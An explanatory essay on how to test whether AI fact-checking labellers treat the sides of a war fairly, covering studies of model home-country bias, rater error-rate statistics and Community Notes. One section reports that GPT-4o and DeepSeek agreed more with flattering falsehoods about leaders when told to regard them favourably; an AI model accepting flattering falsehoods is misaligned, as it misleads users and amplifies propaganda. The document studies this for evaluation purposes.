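A perfect score for even treatment could be a bad sign in a labeller. If a model were asked to argue that an American missile hit the school in Minab, and then that an Iranian one did, it would earn full marks for two equally detailed essays with equally strong evidence. But the evidence for an Iranian missile is weaker, so the second essay would have to invent some. Both companies' guidelines recognise this problem. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises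 one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Someone still has to decide which claims meet these conditions.

An evaluator could adapt Anthropic's method by pairing claims with the same status, such as a true claim that helps Russia and an equally well-documented true claim that helps Ukraine. The labeller should mark both as true. The evaluator could also compare the answers' length and their use of qualifications such as "however", because a labeller could mark both claims as true and still leave readers with a lopsided impression by casting doubt on only one of them.

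### Home countries and flattering falsehoods

For international disputes, a model's home country may matter more than its party politics. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Grok from the United States, Mistral from France and DeepSeek from China. Over three days in March 2025, each model completed between 1,200 and 10,000 questionnaires, rating six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the domestic economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

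The models showed little bias toward their home countries. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably, although Trump was by then president of the country that produced two of the models. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the others did. Grok was especially positive about Zelensky, even though its owner, Elon Musk, was publicly criticising him. DeepSeek came closest to favouring its own country. It rated Xi Jinping and Putin higher than the Western models did, but it still rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among places and organisations.

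The ratings also varied by language. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o showed a broadly similar pattern, though it rated Xi much lower overall. The developer's country therefore cannot be the only explanation, and Chang and colleagues suggest that models largely reproduce the views in their training text.

These ratings have the same weakness as flagging rates. A model that rates Putin below Macron on human rights may be biased, or it may be responding to their records. Chang and colleagues therefore tested whether a favourable view of a leader makes a model more likely to accept false claims. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, on the same five-point scale, and then asked how far the models agreed with two false statements about that leader, one flattering and one hostile. For Putin, the statements were that he rides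 bears and that he ordered the destruction of all Covid vaccine stockpiles.

Both models agreed more with the flattering falsehoods as their assigned opinion of the leader became more favourable. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods fell only slightly as its assigned opinion improved, and DeepSeek's hardly changed for Xi or Macron. Chang and colleagues think that safeguards against abusive content block hostile falsehoods but let flattering ones through. If so, propaganda that glorifies a leader may get past a model more easily than propaganda that attacks one.

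The experiment shows that a model will play an admirer or a critic when told to, but not that DeepSeek's own mild preference for Xi makes it believe falsehoods about him. The result matters for operators, who could add such an opinion to a labeller's instructions, but it is weak evidence about an unaltered model. The researchers repeated each favourability setting 500 times, which makes the averages precise, but the results for each leader rest on only two statements. One of the hostile statements was the false claim that Macron's wife is transgender, which a model might reject because of the subject rather than its opinion of Macron. Because the test included no true statements, it also can't distinguish greater credulity from a general willingness to agree with praise.

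Chang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek wrote before its answers. When rating Xi, it wrote that the topic was "highly sensitive" and that it should avoid commenting on domestic policies, then declared firm support for Xi's leadership. The researchers read this as direct evidence of a built-in restriction. It is evidence that the model was avoiding something, but the model could have learned that caution from Chinese texts without explicit instruction from its developer.

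Their most useful comparison for an evaluator is between models. DeepSeek's rating of Xi means little alone, but it can be compared with three other models' ratings of him on the same questions. Flags can be compared the same way. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each judge the same 400 factual claims, 200 that help the United States and 200 that help China.

| | Flags on claims that help the US | Flags on claims that help China |
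|---|---|---|
| American model | 31% | 52% |
| Chinese model | 48% | 36% |

Either row could have come from a fair labeller, but they could not both have. A labeller that is better than chance and has equal error rates on both sides will flag more of whichever side's claims are more often false. Both models saw the same claims, and so the same share of false claims from each side, yet each flagged the other country's claims more. With 200 claims a side, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. At least one model must therefore have unequal error rates, and the evaluator can establish this without knowing which claims are true. Grok and Perplexity would pass this check because both rated Republican posts inaccurate more often, but any two models with the same bias would also pass.

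## Estimating error rates when there is no answer key

If an American model and a Chinese model each flag the other country's claims more often, at least one of them is unfair, but the comparison doesn't show which. Doctors have the same difficulty when two imperfect tests disagree about a patient. Treating one test as the answer key makes the other look worse than it is. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) mentions a study that took physicians' diagnoses as correct and so overstated a computer's errors. Statisticians have found ways to estimate every rater's error rates at once, using only the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the raters.

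### Three readers and 1,692 X-rays

The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In their data, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, but there was no record of who was really fit.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) uses yes-or-no judgments by three experienced readers of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Each reader recorded whether the lining of each man's lungs had thickened.

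| Who saw thickening | Men |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 |
| Only reader 1 | 23 |
| Only reader 2 | 59 |
| Only reader 3 | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
| All three | 34 |

Dawid and Skene's algorithm would work through these counts as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at the truth. At least two readers saw thickening in 76 men, so treat those 76 as affected and the other 1,616 as healthy.
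2. Score each reader against the guess. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 affected men (14%) and raised false alarms about 23 of the 1,616 healthy ones (1.4%).
3. Use the readers' error rates to calculate each man's chance of being affected.
4. Score the readers again, using the new chances. A man with a 10% chance counts as one-tenth of an affected man and nine-tenths of a healthy one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

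Step 3 uses the odds rule, with one factor for each reader:

- odds that a man is affected = (affected men ÷ healthy men) × reader 1's factor × reader 2's factor × reader 3's factor
- factor for a reader who saw thickening = detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate
- factor for a reader who did not = (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

On the first pass, a man has a 10% chance of being affected if only reader 1 saw thickening. The chance is 2% if only reader 2 saw it, because reader 2 raises more false alarms. Rescoring the readers with these probabilities raises the estimate of reader 1's miss rate from 14% to 17%.

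The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", moves towards the error rates that make the observed counts most probable. For the X-rays, Walter and Irwig estimate that the readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of affected men. Majority voting gives only 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, because it counts a man as healthy whenever two readers miss him. The final estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men were affected.

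Three readers are enough because the table's eight rows must add up to 1,692, which leaves seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of men affected. With two readers, there would be only three free numbers for five unknowns.

The same arithmetic works for claims. An evaluator could use the verdicts of a labeller and two fact-checkers, and run the calculation separately for operator-favouring and opponent-favouring claims. Each run would have seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the evaluator could measure partisan asymmetry without reference labels. Toloka's *DawidSkene* documents a ready-made version of the algorithm for combining workers' answers. The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that among claims with the same true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

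### Two skin tests in two populations

Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they judge two populations. They compared the Mantoux test, an established skin test for tuberculosis, with the newer Tine test, using data from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | Both tests positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
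|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

The four numbers in each row add up to a fixed total, so each population gives three independent numbers, six in all. The six unknowns are the miss rates of the two tests, their false-alarm rates, and the share of infected people in each population. Solving for them gives infection rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%.

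Hui and Walter could check these results because other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of those patients and the Tine test missed 3.3%, so the method's estimates were close even without an answer key.

The Hui-Walter method needs two populations with different infection rates. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists two further assumptions: each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the tests' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

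### Raters who copy the same communiqué

News organisations in a country at war often repeat the same official statement. Suppose three newspapers rate 100 claims about air strikes, 50 false and 50 true. Two copy their verdicts from the defence ministry's statements, which are wrong about 10 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones. The third sends its own reporters and gets every claim right.

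| The claim is really | Both copying newspapers' verdict | Third newspaper's verdict | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | 40 |
| False | True | False | 10 |
| True | False | True | 10 |
| True | True | True | 40 |

The majority verdict always matches the ministry's. The copying newspapers therefore have a perfect record when measured against it, while the third newspaper appears to catch only 80% of false claims and to flag 20% of true ones. Repeating the steps does not change these estimates.

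A better first guess would not correct the estimate for the third newspaper. If the other two each made independent mistakes on 20% of claims, they would disagree on about 32 of the 100. They never disagree, so a method that assumes independence must attribute their agreement to accuracy.

Walter and Irwig warn of this effect. Reader 2 seemed the worst of their three readers, but they note that the same counts could arise if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. Four raters give 15 independent counts from which to estimate nine unknowns, and the six extra counts make it possible to test whether the errors look independent. But the test can miss real dependence, and a poor fit can have causes other than dependence.

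An evaluator who knows that two newspapers copy the ministry should count them as one rater. In some wars that would leave fewer than three raters. Language models are not an easy source of more raters, because many of them were trained on the same text and search the same web. DFRLab recorded Grok rejecting the fake airport video by citing a community note, so Grok and the note should count as one rater in that case.

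Opposing raters also break the independence assumption if the evaluator pools both sides' claims. Indian and Pakistani raters may each wrongly flag true claims that help the other country, so when one is wrong about a claim, the other is less likely to be. Analysing each country's claims separately removes much of this dependence, but not the dependence between two raters on the same side.

### Treating the two sides as two populations

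Hui and Walter's method needs two populations in which the labeller makes errors at the same rate. Dividing claims about a war by the side they help gives two populations, but the evaluator would then have to assume that the error rates are equal, which is what they want to test.

Suppose a labeller favours the ministry that runs it, while a fact-checker treats both sides alike. Their errors are independent, and the evaluator has enough claims that sampling error can be ignored.

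| | Real rate, operator-favouring claims | Real rate, opponent-favouring claims | Hui and Walter's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's detection rate | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Labeller's false-alarm rate | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Fact-checker's detection rate | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Fact-checker's false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Share of claims that are false | 30% | 60% | 25% and 64% |

The solution makes the biased labeller look almost perfect and the fair fact-checker look mediocre. The labeller flags 24.5% of the claims that favour the operator and 62% of those that favour the opponent. Bias causes part of that increase, but the method can attribute it only to a difference in how many claims are false, so the labeller seems very good at detecting false claims. The fact-checker's flag rate rises less, from 34% to 58%, so it seems worse at detecting them.

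The solution also reproduces all the observed counts exactly, so the evaluator can't detect the bias by checking the fit. A larger bias might be noticeable because it can produce impossible estimates. The equations give a detection rate of 107% for the ministry's labeller in the original two-sided table when that labeller is paired with the same fact-checker.

The evaluator could instead divide the claims that help each side by another trait, such as their source. Claims from anonymous accounts may be false more often than claims from news agencies. The evaluator could then run the method once on the claims that help India and once on those that help Pakistan, to estimate the labeller's error rates separately for each country. This works only if the labeller judges claims from anonymous accounts and agencies equally well, which is doubtful if it uses the source as a clue.

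### The solution in which true and false trade places

The equations also have a mirror solution. If the evaluator swaps each rater's detection rate with its false-alarm rate, and the share of false claims with the share of true ones, the predicted counts stay the same. In the mirror solution to the tuberculosis example, 97.3% of the school district is infected, and the Mantoux test is positive in 0.7% of infected people and 96.6% of healthy ones.

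Hui and Walter rule this out by assuming that the standard test beats chance, meaning it is positive more often in infected people than in healthy ones. That assumption is safe for a test doctors already use, but much less safe for raters judging claims in a war. A rater that follows the Russian General Staff's denials, as Russian courts did, could easily be worse than chance on claims about Russian war crimes. If two of three raters were like that, an algorithm that starts from the majority would settle on the solution in which those two are right and the third is wrong.

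An evaluator can use a small set of settled claims to identify the correct solution. It is enough to establish that one rater beats chance, because the mirror solution reverses all the raters together. This takes far fewer claims than measuring the rater's error rates, but the settled claims must be of the same kind as the contested ones. A rater's good record on troop movements wouldn't show that it beats chance on massacres.

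### How Community Notes looks for agreement across camps

X's Community Notes programme does not try to estimate who is right. Its algorithm looks for agreement across opposing camps. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they developed at Twitter, as X was then called. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts each rating as

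- predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoints. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion. The algorithm infers these positions from which raters agreed about which notes. Its inputs don't define the scale or include anyone's position on it.

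The original version showed a note publicly if i_n was at least 0.40, classed it as not helpful if i_n was −0.08 or below, and required more ratings for anything in between. In the following invented example, the two camps are at positions +1 and −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone.

| | Average rating, camp A | Average rating, camp B | Raters from camp A | Average of all ratings | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
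| Note 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Note 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Note 1 would win a simple vote because the many raters from camp A give it a higher average. The algorithm attributes that support to viewpoint and publishes only note 2. The real calculation also penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible.

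In a survey of Twitter users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found such notes helpful. These figures show whether the notes persuaded people and seemed helpful, not whether they were accurate, and people in both parties can be wrong about the same claim. The original algorithm also dropped raters who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Raters who were right when most others were wrong could therefore lose their influence on later notes.

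*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes adding a measure of each rater's quality to the formula, partly to make manipulation harder. This brings the system closer to Dawid and Skene's method, which also gives better raters more weight.

### Community Notes in wartime

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) rebuilt the basic algorithm from 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes. They used keywords to sort some of the notes by topic and compared how many notes X had published on each topic.

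| Topic | Notes with at least five ratings | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 10.85% |

About 94,000 of the notes on Israel and Gaza never appeared under a post or did not stay there. An evaluator can't infer from this that the posts were accurate, because a note may fail if it is wrong, if the camps disagree, or if too few people rate it. The evaluator should treat the absence of a published note as an abstention. Published notes, like fact-checkers' verdicts, cover few accurate posts, so they are of little use for estimating a labeller's false-alarm rate.

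A shortage of raters explains much of the gap for some languages. X published 7.76% of Greek-language notes. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate.

The camps may be the wrong ones for a war. Andreou and Sirivianos read the main scale as left against right, so raters on the left and right can agree on a note about Gaza even when Israelis and Palestinians do not. They also found a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. To test whether it reflected more than the topics of the notes, they estimated raters' positions without using any notes about Ukraine or Covid, then predicted how the same people rated notes about Ukraine. Adding raters' positions on the second scale reduced the prediction error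 by more than twice as much as adding their positions on the first had. This is good evidence that one scale is not enough, though the researchers caution that it does not prove the second scale measures trust in institutions.

The second scale affects which notes X publishes. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some notes may have gone unpublished because they were worse. Requiring agreement on both scales would make the system stricter, while accepting agreement on either would let more notes through. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

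Notes can also come too late. Early in the Israel–Hamas war, according to ProPublica, the notes on two viral posts from impostor accounts were viewed about 900,000 times, less than 15% as often as the posts. In the 2026 war with Iran, Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* counted more than 5,000 proposed notes that mentioned AI-generated content, though the search terms included "bot", so some of these notes may have been about something else. The share of all notes that users rated helpful had been falling, and X can't assign volunteers to a crisis the way it could assign staff.

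Organised groups can push a note back below the threshold. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. It was attached to a post about Jacqueline Kennedy, but a government at war could use the same tactic.

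Meta runs a similar programme in the United States. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, recommends against introducing it in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. The Board cites delays, manipulation by states and armed groups, and internet shutdowns that stop people from taking part. Iran's shutdown on the day of the Minab strike would have kept most local witnesses from rating anything. The advice is precautionary, since the Board had no results from Meta's programme in a war.

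### Admissions against interest

A few wartime claims can be checked with unusual confidence because the side they hurt has confirmed them. General Chauhan confirmed that India had lost jets, and the Ukrainian navy confirmed that the Snake Island guards had been captured. American courts apply similar reasoning. They generally exclude hearsay but admit some statements that exposed the speaker to such serious loss or punishment that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

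A ministry's admissions are especially useful for testing its labeller. Each admission supplies a true claim that helps the ministry's opponent. If the ministry had earlier denied the claim, the denial is a false claim that helps the ministry. The evaluator has to use labeller answers saved before the admission.

Governments choose what to admit, which can bias error rates estimated from their admissions. They are most likely to admit what others can already prove, and a labeller is least likely to get those claims wrong. Suppose 100 true claims embarrass a ministry and it eventually admits 10 of them. Its labeller had flagged one of those 10 as false, and 40 of the other 90. The false-alarm rate estimated from the admitted claims is 10%, but the real rate is 41%.

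Governments also differ in how much they admit. If one country has an inquisitive parliament and press and its enemy has neither, most of the admissions will come from the first. The evaluator would then have many true claims that embarrass the open country but few that embarrass the closed one, so the closed country's labeller would barely be tested. The evaluator should never treat a government's silence as evidence that a claim is false.

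It can also be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. A government may exaggerate its losses to win foreign aid or to justify retaliation, or concede a small error to distract from a larger one. A captured soldier's confession usually serves the captors. The evaluator should accept an admission only if the speaker was free to deny it, and should accept only the specific point conceded.

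### Panels with members from both sides

An evaluator can also recruit a panel with equal numbers from each side and have its members agree on rules of evidence before they see any claims. If they saw the claims first, they could favour whichever rules produced the answers they wanted. Psychologists use a similar arrangement called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design an experiment together and agree in advance what each result would mean.

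For India and Pakistan, the rules might require two people to independently confirm where and when a video was filmed before it counts as evidence, and give no weight to an army's account of its own success without other evidence. Each panellist would then judge each claim privately. A claim would get a reference label only if most of the Indian members and most of the Pakistani members reached the same verdict. Otherwise it would stay unresolved.

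Agreeing on rules in advance still leaves room for bias, because panellists can often guess whom a rule will help. An army that controls the sites of most strikes benefits from a rule requiring inspection on the ground. The evaluator could test the draft rules on an older war in which neither country took part and whose facts historians have established. If the rules left most of one army's proven crimes unresolved, the panel would need to change them before starting.

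The people willing to serve are not typical of their countries either. A Russian panelist who agreed that Russian troops had committed the killings in Bucha could be prosecuted for spreading "knowingly false information". Exiles could take the Russian seats, but many of them oppose the government, so they might share more assumptions with the Ukrainian panelists than their nationality suggests. Anonymity would protect panelists who still live in Russia, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check who they are.

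The requirement for agreement also gives each half of the panel a veto. Suppose countries A and B have each made 50 false claims. A's panellists concede 30, while B's concede only the 10 most blatant. The evaluator would then have reference labels for 40 false claims, three-quarters of them from A. B's 10 would also be easier for a labeller to catch, so the labeller could appear tougher on B than it really is. Settling a random sample of the vetoed claims would show how large this effect was.
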